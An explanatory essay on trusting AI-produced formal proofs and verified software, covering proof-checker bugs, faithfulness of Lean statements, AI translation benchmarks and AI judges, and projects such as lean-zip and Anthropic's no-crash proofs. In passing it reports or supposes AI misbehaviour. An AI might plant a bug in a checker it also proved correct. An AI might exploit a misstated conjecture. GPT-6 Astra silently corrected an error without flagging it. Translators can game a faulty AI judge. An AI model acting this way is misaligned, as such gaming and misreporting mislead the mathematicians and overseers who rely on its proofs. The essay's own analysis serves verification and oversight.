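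A second checker protects better against honest mistakes than against deception. An honest mistake gets through only if it happens to trigger a bug in every checker, which is extremely unlikely. Someone who wants to deceive only needs each checker to have some bug, because one proof can exploit them all. The Collatz proof exploited bugs in two checkers. A third checker with different bugs would have made this harder, but anyone who knows which checkers the recipient will run can prepare for each of them.

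### Proving a checker correct

A proof that a checker is sound would cover every possible input, whereas testing can only find the bugs that somebody thought to test for.

Carneiro began such a proof for lean4lean and found a soundness bug while trying to prove that a shortcut in the kernel was always safe. The proof failed because a number the kernel stored with each expression could overflow, after which the kernel might treat two different types as equal. Lean's developers fixed the bug after Carneiro reported it. The published version of the proof covers the main functions that work out and compare types, but not inductive types, where the Collatz bug was. De Moura thinks finishing the proof would have exposed that bug too. Breitner mentions a rumour that AI has now completed the work, though nobody has published it.

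Breitner did not want to wait, so two days after Gopinathan's report he asked Claude for a checker that would justify each of its steps in a small system for set theory, built in the LCF style. Each proof it accepted would come with its own justification, so nobody would have to prove anything about the checker in general. After a few weeks the program could handle a good part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow, and Breitner abandoned it.

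Con-leche takes the more usual approach of one proof for the whole program. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof, under what de Moura calls heavy supervision by Breitner. The theorem is that every collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In the model, each type corresponds to a set, and each expression to a member of its type's set. The proposition `False` corresponds to the empty set. A proof of `False` would have to correspond to a member of that set, which has none, so the theorem implies that con-leche never accepts such a proof.

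The model follows Carneiro's earlier model of Lean's logic, and the theorem assumes that the set theory behind it is consistent. Given that assumption, the proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's checking algorithm. It also addresses the worry that Lean's logic might be inconsistent, at least for everything con-leche accepts. The additional safety does not slow checking, and on Mathlib con-leche needs about 30 percent fewer instructions than the official kernel.

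The theorem is about con-leche as written in Lean, but a computer runs the compiled version, so a mistake in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make the program misbehave. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's algorithm. For compiler or runtime mistakes to make both programs accept a false theorem, the same proof would have to exploit errors in two separately developed compilers or runtimes.

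Candle's developers, who include Kumar, proved in HOL4 that every theorem the system produces is valid, and their proof extends to the machine code that the processor executes. They could do this because they built Candle on CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has its own correctness proof. HOL Light's small kernel also gave them less to verify. A similar project for Rocq, MetaRocq, has verified much of a checker, but Carneiro notes that the checker can't yet process Rocq's standard library.

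### The program that checked the proof

People wanted con-leche because they no longer fully trusted Lean's official kernel. That same kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof, which looks circular. Having another program check the proof would only raise the question of whether that program can be trusted, and so on without end.

Three things would have to go wrong for con-leche to accept a false theorem. First, con-leche would need to have a soundness bug. Second, its correctness proof, which would then be invalid, would have to pass the official kernel by triggering a soundness bug there. Third, somebody would have to submit a false theorem that exploits the bug in con-leche. It is hard to see how this could happen by accident, since even the elaborator would normally stop an honest author from triggering a bug like the one behind the Collatz proof.

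It could happen on purpose, however. An AI system wrote both con-leche and its proof, and the official kernel's acceptance of the proof is not enough to rule out that the system planted a bug. Breitner's supervision gives some protection, and so does the option of checking the proof with other programs. One of the valid tests in the Kernel Arena is named con-leche and appears to be an export of the project. Nanoda accepts it. Con-leche does too, but this adds little evidence, because a faulty checker might well approve its own faulty proof.

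The regress is not vicious, because people have reasons to trust a kernel before another checker has certified it. They can read its code, which is short compared with the proofs it checks, and test it on proofs they know are invalid. They can also look at what experts and AI systems have found when searching it for mistakes. None of this proves the kernel correct, but it gives each checker some credibility of its own, and a correctness proof adds to that.

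Gödel's second theorem implies that no proof could remove the need for trust entirely. People who rely on con-leche's theorem have to accept its assumption about set theory and trust that its formal statement expresses what it means for a checker to be sound. They also have to trust the compilers, the operating system and the processor, although running the check on different machines makes an unnoticed failure in these less likely.

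Lean's command for rechecking a project now has a paranoid mode, which runs the official kernel and the four others that come with Lean. It also runs a version of the official kernel that is designed to stop if its memory is corrupted, instead of silently giving a wrong answer. De Moura asks users to report any proof on which the kernels disagree. Some checkers reject unusual but valid proofs, so a disagreement does not always mean that the theorem is false. An expert on proof checkers has to find the cause, but can usually do so without understanding the theorem.

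## Whether the formal statement means what was intended

Suppose someone defines "prime" in Lean to mean "odd", and then proves that there are infinitely many primes. The kernel will correctly accept the proof, because there are infinitely many odd numbers. It checks the proof against the formal statement, in which "prime" means whatever the author defined it to mean. According to Lean's guide to validating proofs, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement".

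Somebody therefore has to judge whether the formalization is faithful, that is, whether the formal definitions and statement mean the same as the informal ones. This takes far less reading than the proof would, since only the definitions that the statement depends on can change its meaning. Definitions that appear only in the proof can be odd or even empty, like the condition that Nielsen found in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

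Kevin Buzzard asks four questions about a Lean proof. Only the first, whether the formal statement matches the informal one, requires a person to judge what the statement means. The others are whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement from the accepted axioms, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. Computers can do most of the work of answering these. Buzzard writes on Xena that a mathematician who knows Lean will usually, but not always, find the first question easy.

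### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Buzzard gives this formal sentence as an example:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Fermat's Last Theorem could be misstated in Lean as "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ." This is false because Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still compiles because it is well formed. A correct version would require a, b and c to be greater than 0.

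This mistake would do little harm to someone looking for a proof, because no proof of a false sentence should pass the kernel. A mistake that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous. Suppose the author excludes 0 but writes "for some n ≥ 3" instead of "for every n ≥ 3". The sentence is now true, and proving it for n = 3 is enough. That proof has been known for more than two centuries. The kernel would accept it, and the list of axioms would look normal. Contradictory assumptions are worse still, since anything follows from them.

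A false formal statement can also mislead people who would accept a disproof. An AI system asked to settle an open conjecture might find that the formal version fails at 0 and return a valid disproof of something nobody had conjectured.

### The Riemann hypothesis, clause by clause

For complex numbers s with a real part greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and there is exactly one smooth way to extend it to all other complex numbers except 1. Here is Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis, with an explanation of each line after the dashes:

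```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ)                            -- for every complex number s,
    (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)            -- if zeta is 0 at s,
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))   -- and s is not -2, -4, -6, ...,
    (_ : s ≠ 1),                       -- and s is not 1,
    s.re = 1 / 2                       -- then the real part of s is 1/2
```

The zeta function is 0 at every negative even number. These are called the trivial zeros, and the hypothesis is about all the others. If the definition did not exclude them, −2 would be a counterexample, because its real part is −2. Here too it matters that ℕ starts at 0, so that −2(n + 1) takes the values −2, −4, −6 and so on. If the definition used −2n instead, it would also exclude 0. That would be harmless only because zeta is −1/2 at 0, which a reader would have to know.

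The last line could also have gone wrong, because Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, which would make 1 / 2 equal 0. Here the real part of s is a real number, so Lean treats 1 and 2 as real numbers too, and 1 / 2 is one half.

The condition s ≠ 1 excludes a point where mathematicians give the zeta function no value, because the function grows without limit near it. In Lean, however, a function must return a value for every input of the right type. One could restrict the function to numbers other than 1, but every use of it would then need a proof that the input is not 1. Lean, Rocq and Isabelle usually fill such gaps with arbitrary "junk values" instead, such as 1/0 = 0. This does not lead to contradictions, because a theorem such as (a/b) × b = a still requires b to be nonzero.

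*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) explains that zeta's junk value at 1 is a by-product of how Mathlib constructs the function, not a deliberate choice. Mathlib starts with a function that has a value everywhere, subtracts 1/s and 1/(1 − s), and multiplies the result by a factor involving π. At s = 1, the term 1/(1 − s) becomes 1/0, which Lean evaluates as 0, so zeta gets an ordinary number as its value.

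When Loeffler first announced a formal version of the hypothesis, it lacked the condition s ≠ 1. Buzzard and the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that nobody knew what value Mathlib's zeta function had at 1. If the value had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero with real part 1, and the formal hypothesis would have been trivially false. A long calculation showed that the value is (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.98, where γ is a constant of about 0.577. Loeffler and Stoll warn that an AI system could exploit a similar oversight, and mathematicians might then believe that it had settled the real conjecture.

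*The Twenty Lines*, a page on Artificial Wasteland (a website about machine-checked results), removes the conditions from the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis one at a time and uses Lean to prove what changes. The statement becomes false if it no longer excludes the trivial zeros, but removing s ≠ 1 leaves an equivalent statement because the junk value assigned to ζ(1) happens not to be 0.

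The other theorems in the November 2026 release concern Dirichlet L-functions, and fewer people had studied their wording because most of it was new. Two of them apply only to zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. They would be false if they also covered zeros with real part exactly 0, since some L-functions have such zeros.

Mathlib's definition, the file that spells out the release's own statements, and the five lines that name the theorems total nineteen lines, compared with 17 million for the original proof. But these lines depend on other Mathlib definitions, and the original proof and Anthropic's shorter one use different versions of Mathlib. According to Artificial Wasteland, Sutherland found that the top-level definitions were the same in both versions but some lower-level ones differed, and did not formally check that the two versions are equivalent.

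### Statements that take thousands of lines

The Riemann hypothesis is easy to state in Lean because Mathlib already contains the zeta function. Other famous statements need concepts that Mathlib lacks. The Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem in geometry, is an extreme case. On Xena, Buzzard describes a proposed formalization for Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures that needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib just to state the conjecture.

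Axiom, an AI company, has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem lists all of these groups, including 26 "sporadic" ones that belong to no infinite family. The file that states the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines of an AI-generated library, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the crucial definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

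This reasoning is mostly good, though it sounds circular. If a faulty definition had left one of the groups off the list, the theorem would be false, and the kernel could accept a proof of it only if the kernel had a bug. The proof is therefore strong evidence that the list is missing nothing, but weaker evidence that it includes nothing extra. If one entry were defined so loosely that it covered every finite simple group, the theorem would be true but worthless. A reader still has to rule that out, which is easier than checking every detail of every group.

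Sometimes the Lean code released with a paper does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI's October 2026 release included 290 results with Lean code, and by Buzzard's count this is true of about 38 of them. OpenAI had claimed only that the code went with the papers. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers an impressive achievement but not the paper's main result.

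Code that proves a paper's main theorem may not confirm the paper's argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorized the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). Asked to write this argument in Lean, the model corrected the error without flagging it and produced a valid proof, so the Lean code did not confirm the written proof.

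Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper controls a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker. They accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong. The discrepancy matters to anyone who wants to use the paper's lemmas, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

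An informal statement can also miss what people intended. According to Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, OpenAI's proof seems to qualify for the million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole. Even a faithful formalization of the official problem would include that loophole.

### Compiling the code and matching the statement

Buzzard's question about compiling can be hard to answer for practical reasons. When Anthropic asked him to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, after which the company lent him a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory.

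*The Footprint Moved*, published on the website Artificial Wasteland, reports asking Buzzard's questions about the 26 Lean files behind the site's own pages. Six kernels accepted all the files, but two files no longer compiled with the newest version of Lean. Eight theorems now depended on the axiom of choice, although nobody had edited them, because Lean's library had replaced a lemma they used. The most common problem was that statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. There were thirteen such statements, and no kernel could have detected them.

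Comparator can check whether the code proves the requested statement. The person who wants the proof writes a challenge file, which contains the statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. The author supplies a solution file with the same statement and a real proof. Comparator checks that every definition the statement uses is the same in both files, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. Comparing the definitions would catch an author who had redefined the Riemann hypothesis as `True`.

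Sutherland used con-leche's version of this comparison on the Riemann proof, and it confirmed all five theorems. The challenge file is short and imports only Mathlib, but it and its dependencies total 51,692 declarations. Nobody reads all of these for each new theorem. People rely on the Mathlib contributors who reviewed them and on the many other theorems that use them.

Comparator cannot detect a mistake in the challenge file, since an honest solution will contain the same mistake. It also gives less protection when the solver has to supply a definition as well as a proof. *Comparator*, the tool's documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package site, gives an example in which the challenge is to define a proposition X and prove that the Riemann hypothesis holds exactly when X does. The challenger hopes that X will be `True` or `False`, which would settle the hypothesis. The solver can instead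 define X as the Riemann hypothesis, which makes the proof trivial. Comparator accepts this, so the documentation requires an additional check, possibly by a person, whenever solvers fill in definitions.

For the question about bugs in the kernel, the best safeguard is to run several independent checkers, as Sutherland did.

### Testing a definition

People can test a formal definition by proving things that ought to be true of it. Mathlib has proofs of Euler's formula ζ(2) = π²/6 and his formula for zeta as a product over the primes. The product formula fixes the value of zeta wherever the real part of s is greater than 1. Mathlib also has a proof that its zeta function is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Together, the product formula and differentiability determine the function everywhere except at 1, which is where the first formal version of the Riemann hypothesis nearly went wrong.

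Few definitions have a complete set of tests. If someone mistakenly defined "prime" as "odd", the definition would pass tests that 3, 5 and 7 are prime and that 4, 6 and 8 are not. Testing 2 or 9 would expose the mistake, but the tester has to think of trying those numbers. The tests are also formal statements that someone has to read correctly, although they are often simpler than the definition.

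Another safeguard is for two groups to formalize the same statement independently and then prove that their versions are equivalent. The groups are unlikely to make matching mistakes unless both misunderstand the original in the same way. In 2020 Brandon Gomes and Alex Kontorovich wrote a Lean version of the Riemann hypothesis based on the series 1 − 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ − …, which converges at s = 1. Loeffler and Stoll thought it would be interesting to prove this version equivalent to Mathlib's, but had not attempted it.

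A proof that the two versions of the hypothesis are equivalent would need careful reading now that there is a Lean proof of the hypothesis. If someone can prove each version separately, the equivalence follows even if the two are unrelated. The equivalence proof is informative only if it derives each version from the other.

Expert review is another check, and it can require surprisingly little training. In *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), Taylor, a mathematician with little programming experience, estimates that about ten hours of classes were enough preparation to check confidently that an AI system had correctly formalized Taylor's own papers. Taylor already had most of the relevant expertise because Taylor knew exactly what the theorems were supposed to mean.

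Experts also miss things, particularly where Lean's conventions differ from ordinary mathematics. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a theorem about a nonempty set of square matrices. If the set contains the product of any two of its members and the inverse of each member, it must contain the identity matrix. An AI system translated this into Lean almost word for word. But when a matrix has no inverse, Mathlib uses 0 as a junk value for it. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies every condition in the Lean version without containing the identity, so the translation is false. Three people scored its faithfulness without knowing the AI judges' grades, and gave it 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

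### How often AI translations are faithful

For years researchers measured progress in AI theorem proving with miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems in both English and Lean. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, checked them by hand and found discrepancies between the two versions for more than half of the problems. Sixteen Lean statements were impossible to prove, for example because of missing brackets or a wrong function from the library. Many others were too easy. Some included the answer that contestants had to find, and some covered only non-negative numbers when the original covered all real numbers. The researchers corrected more than 300 statements.

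They also tested two AI translators, Herald and Kimina. Earlier work had used AI to judge the translations: one step translated the Lean statement back into English, and another compared the result with the original. Ospanov and colleagues compared these verdicts with those of people who knew Lean. The table gives the percentage of the original test problems for which each judge approved a translation:

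| Translator | Attempts per problem | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | 1 | 49.6 | 55.3 |
| Herald | 128 | 97.5 | 62.7 |
| Kimina | 1 | 58.6 | 88.1 |
| Kimina | 128 | 98.4 | 90.6 |

With one attempt, the AI judge was stricter than the people. With 128 attempts, its approval rate for Herald almost doubled, while the human rate rose by only about seven percentage points. More attempts gave Herald more chances to produce a good translation, but also many more chances to produce a bad one that the judge would accept. Training a translator to satisfy a faulty judge also risks producing bad translations that the judge accepts.

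When the researchers combined translation and proof and gave no credit for oversimplified problems, the best published systems solved about 36 percent. Earlier papers had reported separate success rates of 97 percent for translation and 69 percent for proof.

Zhang and colleagues studied harder material, 227 statements from four university textbooks. The AI systems translated only the statements, not the proofs. A translation was accepted if it compiled and two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. To test this criterion, three people reviewed 59 randomly chosen cases from another system without seeing the AI grades. The criterion agreed with the human majority in 54 cases, or 91.5 percent. Any two reviewers agreed with each other in 76 to 91 percent of cases, so a single person would not have been clearly more reliable than the criterion.

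An agent based on GPT-5.2 that could search Mathlib and compile its drafts produced translations that compiled for 87.2 percent of the statements, but only 57.7 percent had an accepted translation. Reviewers checked all 67 translations that compiled but failed the criterion, and confirmed by majority that 54 were wrong. In one of these, a condition about loops in the plane had become one that is always true.

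Access to Lean's error messages helped the agent, but changing a statement until the errors disappear can also change its meaning. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges accepted 45 of them. With error messages, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. The number that compiled but did not pass the judges rose from 9 to 76.

Newer models do much better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that compiled for 94.3 and 96.0 percent of the statements, respectively. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83.3 percent for each model, compared with 20.7 percent for its own translations without tools. Two AI reviewers examined the 54 translations that GPT-5.2 rejected and classified only 4 as translation errors. They attributed most of the other rejections to errors by the judge, and some to textbook statements that were false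 or ambiguous.

The new models may have made more than four mistakes, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted, and on earlier examples the AI reviewers had missed about one error in six. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have seen them in training. Still, GPT-5.2's judgments had apparently become less reliable than the translations it was judging.

Zhang and colleagues show why a fixed judge becomes less useful as translators improve. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10 percent of good translations and wrongly accepts 10 percent of bad ones. If 30 percent of all translations are bad, 79 percent of the ones it rejects are actually bad. If only 1 percent are bad, that share falls to 8 percent, and people who investigate the rejections will mostly find good translations.

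Textbook statements also mostly use concepts that Mathlib already defines. New definitions are probably a harder test. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) cites an expert review of one AI agent's formalization, which found that the agent was weakest at choosing definitions.

### Comparing two formal statements

If a trusted formal version of a statement already exists, a computer can compare a new translation with it. The natural method is to prove that each statement implies the other, but this accepts far too many unrelated statements. For example, "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" are logically equivalent in Lean because both are provable. A better prover can prove more of these unrelated statements equivalent.

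Li and colleagues therefore restrict how a program may turn one statement into the other. It may rearrange the logic, rewrite a part using an equation or equivalence from the library, change variables, or weaken the statement in a few simple ways. A chain of such steps must exist in each direction. The program examines the proof term rather than the tactics to see whether the proof really uses the other statement.

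They tested this on 1,303 pairs of statements, 369 of which they judged equivalent. The program accepted 242 of the equivalent pairs and none of the others. BEq+, an earlier method, accepted 228 equivalent pairs and 10 that were not. On another 100 non-equivalent pairs, chosen to be difficult, BEq+ accepted 54 and the new program accepted none.

The researchers also let a language model write the equivalence proofs. With two of the four prompts, it proved both directions for about two in five of the non-equivalent pairs. These proofs were valid but did not show that the meanings matched. A program that checked whether each proof used only the permitted kinds of step rejected all 104 non-equivalent pairs and, with the best prompt, accepted 81.1 percent of 407 equivalent ones.

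A failure to match is only weak evidence that a translation is unfaithful. *SemantEq* can miss faithful translations, and *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (2026) notes that a "not equivalent" verdict from BEq+ may only mean that its search for a proof failed. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) compared another automatic check with the judgments of two mathematics experts. The check passed only translations the experts had approved, but it missed three other approved translations because their supporting definitions had different names.

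BEq+ also compares only theorems. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) presents a checker that compares definitions as well, and it agreed with BEq+ on 90.9 percent of 19,072 theorems. But any method that compares a translation with a trusted version will pass a wrong translation if the trusted version contains the same mistake.

### Whether judging a translation is mechanical

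Comparing two formal statements can be mechanical once people have decided what counts as the same meaning. Li and colleagues decide this by assuming that rewriting a statement with Mathlib's equations and equivalences preserves its meaning, though they acknowledge that this does not always hold in Mathlib. Somebody also has to compare at least one formal version with the informal original, and no list of permitted steps leads from an English sentence to a Lean sentence.

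Bastounis and colleagues argue that no program could do this for all mathematical texts. A faithful translation has to resolve the ambiguities in the original, and they show that this is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop and which no program can solve in general. Their result makes it unlikely that anyone will find a kernel for translation, a small program that gives the right verdict on every case. It does not imply that a particular statement is hard to translate, or that people have an ability that programs lack. Programs can show that many particular programs stop, and mathematicians agree about what the Riemann hypothesis means.

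Disagreements among human judges also suggest that deciding whether a translation keeps the intended meaning is not a matter of following a rule. One translation in the study by Zhang and colleagues omitted a property because the type of the function already guaranteed it. Both AI judges gave it 10 out of 10, but two of the three people rejected it. The judges disagreed about whether a property counts as stated if the type supplies it, and the answer was not in the textbook. *Fyan* (2026) describes rechecking 300 translations against a strict criterion that allowed a difference only if a reader would immediately see that it didn't affect the meaning. Of the 150 translations labeled "consistent", 56 failed. Most of the change in verdicts came from requiring a closer match.

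AI systems can still judge translations, often about as well as people, but their verdicts are opinions that nobody can check the way they would check a proof. An overseer who relies on such a verdict has to trust the judge, while formal proof makes that trust unnecessary for the rest of the argument.

Breaking the task into parts helps, as the clause-by-clause reading of the Riemann hypothesis shows. Each part is short, and people can use Lean to see what changes when they remove it. But the parts can interact in ways that are easy to miss. The problem at s = 1 came from combining a convention about division with a detail of Mathlib's construction of the zeta function. Someone checking each separately could have accepted both. Buzzard and Ellenberg noticed the problem because they knew that the zeta function has no value at 1 and asked what Lean would do there.

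Premise 3 of the stage argument, that checking requires grasping what coordinates the reasoning, is therefore roughly true of judging a statement. The judge needs to understand the concepts in the theorem, though not those that appear only in its proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, this takes a course in complex analysis. Judging would be much harder if an AI system stated a theorem using a concept it had just invented. The judge would have no textbook or earlier usage to compare the definition with, and would first have to learn the concept, perhaps from the system that invented it.

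## Proofs that software meets its specification

To rely on a theorem about numbers, a reader needs a faithful statement, acceptable axioms and a sound checker. A theorem about software needs more, because people want to run the program on a computer that is not part of the proof. Three conditions must hold, and the checker cannot verify any of them. The specification must require what users want. The model of the program that the proof is about must behave like the code that runs. The environment that the proof assumes, including the processor, the operating system and the available memory, must resemble the real one.

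### A compression library proved in Lean

zlib is a compression library written in C. Web servers, file systems and many other programs use it or its format to shrink data and later restore it exactly. In early 2026 a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib in Lean. The new version, lean-zip, passed the test suite, and the AI then proved theorems about it. In slightly simplified notation, the main one is:

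```
∀ (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8),
  data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024 →
  decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

Here `data` is any sequence of bytes smaller than one gibibyte, and `level` sets the compression effort. The last line requires that decompressing the compressed data succeeds and returns the original. In slides from March 2026, de Moura describes the code as proved "for every possible input", which is slightly more than the theorem covers.

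People can read this theorem without knowing how compression works, which is much of its appeal. But consider these two functions:

```
compress data level := data
decompress data     := .ok data
```

The compression and decompression functions both return their input unchanged. Decompressing the "compressed" data gives back the original, so the pair satisfies the theorem without compressing anything. A program that wrote all its data twice and later discarded the second copy would also satisfy it.

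Requiring the output to always be shorter than the input would not repair the specification, because no lossless compressor can do that. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter strings, including the empty one. Two different inputs would get the same output, and decompression could not restore both. A useful compressor shrinks the kinds of files that people have, and nobody has a formal definition of those, so measuring how much the program shrinks typical files is more informative here than a proof.

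Besides this theorem, the project's proofs cover the compressed format, DEFLATE; Huffman coding, which gives common symbols shorter codes; and a checksum that detects damaged data. A proof that the output is valid DEFLATE would rule out the do-nothing program above, but not a program that puts all its input in uncompressed blocks, which DEFLATE allows. The zlib library does this when set to level 0.

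The main theorem covers decompression only for data that the library itself compressed. In practice, a decompressor receives files from strangers, and some are malformed on purpose.

### What testing the proved library found

In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan tested lean-zip and published the results as *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent running the test would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent then started 16 fuzzers, programs that feed another program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. They ran lean-zip about 105.8 million times in about 19 hours.

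| Part of the software | Proofs about it | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Compression and decompression | Yes | No memory faults |
| Archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files | None | A denial of service: a malformed file could make the program run out of memory and stop |
| Lean's runtime | None | A memory fault: the program could write past the end of a buffer |

Both faults lay outside the proofs. The parser used a size stated in the file without checking it, and nobody had written a specification that forbade this. Lean proofs about programs assume that the runtime works, and the runtime fault violated this assumption about the environment.

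Gopinathan had described everything in the stripped-down copy as verified code, including the archive parser, which turned out to have no theorems. This mistake is easy to make when people call a whole project verified.

The clean result for the proved code is impressive, but the proofs may not fully explain it. The unproved parser had no memory faults of its own either, and the agent credited Lean's type system with eliminating whole classes of bugs. The test was mostly for crashes and memory errors, whereas the main theorem is about getting the right data back, so the result is better evidence that Lean is a safe programming language than that the theorem is valuable.

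Users also have to know which code they are running. The README for kim-em's *lean-zip* lists the C library zlib as a requirement because the package can use it instead of the Lean code. The theorem does not cover zlib. According to zlib's release notes, its developers are still fixing memory faults, including one that the verification company Theorem reported.

### seL4 and CompCert

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to the processor and memory. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof in Isabelle that its C code, about 8,700 lines, does what its specification requires for every input. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, reports that this took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines for each line of C. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some assembly code were correct.

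CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues verified in Coq. It translates C programs into machine code and optimizes them. Leroy's theorem is that any machine code CompCert produces behaves in a way the original program allows. The proof shows that CompCert translates each construct of the language correctly and extends this to whole programs by induction on their structure. The proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to a post from the makers of the verification language Dafny (2025).

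A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy Leroy's theorem, since it would never produce any machine code. Nobody worries about this in practice because people can see that CompCert compiles their programs, just as ordinary use of lean-zip confirms something its theorem leaves out.

In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers, including CompCert, with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. As Gopinathan recounts, they found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimization passes but found some in its unverified front end.

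Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that seL4 and CompCert had bugs even though both were extensively peer reviewed and other researchers built on them. Keles wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". Naming them would have helped with lean-zip, whose proofs did not cover the archive parser.

### Matching the model to the code

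In lean-zip the model and the program are the same text, because Lean is a programming language as well as a proof assistant. Most software is written in other languages, so somebody has to translate it into Lean before proving anything about it there.

An AI system can do this quickly, but Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, warn that the result is only the AI's interpretation of the code. If the translation leaves out an error case, the proof will still succeed. They cite a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that uses the Raft method to keep copies on several machines consistent. Claude returned essentially the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check and had little to do with Etcd. Across leading AI systems, such models scored nearly 100 percent on syntax but only about 46 percent on agreement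 with the real code.

A conventional translation program is more predictable because it applies the same rules every time, so correcting a faulty rule corrects every translation that uses it. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, used two such programs, Aeneas and Hax, on cryptographic code written in Rust. Aeneas could not translate one function because the function was written to work with many types of number, so they rewrote it for a single type and proved theorems about the new version. They state that the two versions are equivalent, but the Lean proof covers only the rewritten one. They also mention an independent analysis that found cases where Hax's output differs in meaning from the Rust original, and say they kept to simple functions for which Hax is reliable.

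Amazon uses testing to connect the Lean model of its language Cedar to the Rust program that customers use. Cedar expresses rules about who may access what, and the model is about a tenth of the size of the program. Every night about 100 million random tests compare the model with the program, de Moura reports, and Amazon releases no new version unless the model, proofs and tests are up to date. Random testing is weaker than a proof because it can miss a rare difference, but it takes much less effort and keeps working as programmers change the code.

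Another option is to prove theorems about the compiled program, the machine instructions that the processor executes, instead of the source code. The proof then covers whatever the compiler produced, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Machine code is long and tedious to reason about, but this matters less now that AI systems can write the proofs.

### Proofs about 123 libraries

In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic and Theorem reported proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continually fuzzes open-source software. Each already had small test programs that pass an input to the library and wait for a failure.

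Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 of these tests into specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each specification requires that for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. An assertion is a condition that a programmer writes into the code because it should always hold at that point. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them.

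A proof that a program never crashes covers far more inputs than fuzzing can. Gopinathan's fuzzers tried about 105.8 million inputs, while the number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), and the Russian news site OpenNET (2026) reports that a program with 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines. The work took a few weeks, compared with 20 person-years for seL4, but Klein and colleagues proved a much stronger property than the absence of crashes.

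Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and wrote fixes for them. One of the bugs was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. A proof about code that Claude repaired does not protect people who still run the old version. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, so outsiders can check them. It is also publishing specifications for some programs that Claude could not prove correct.

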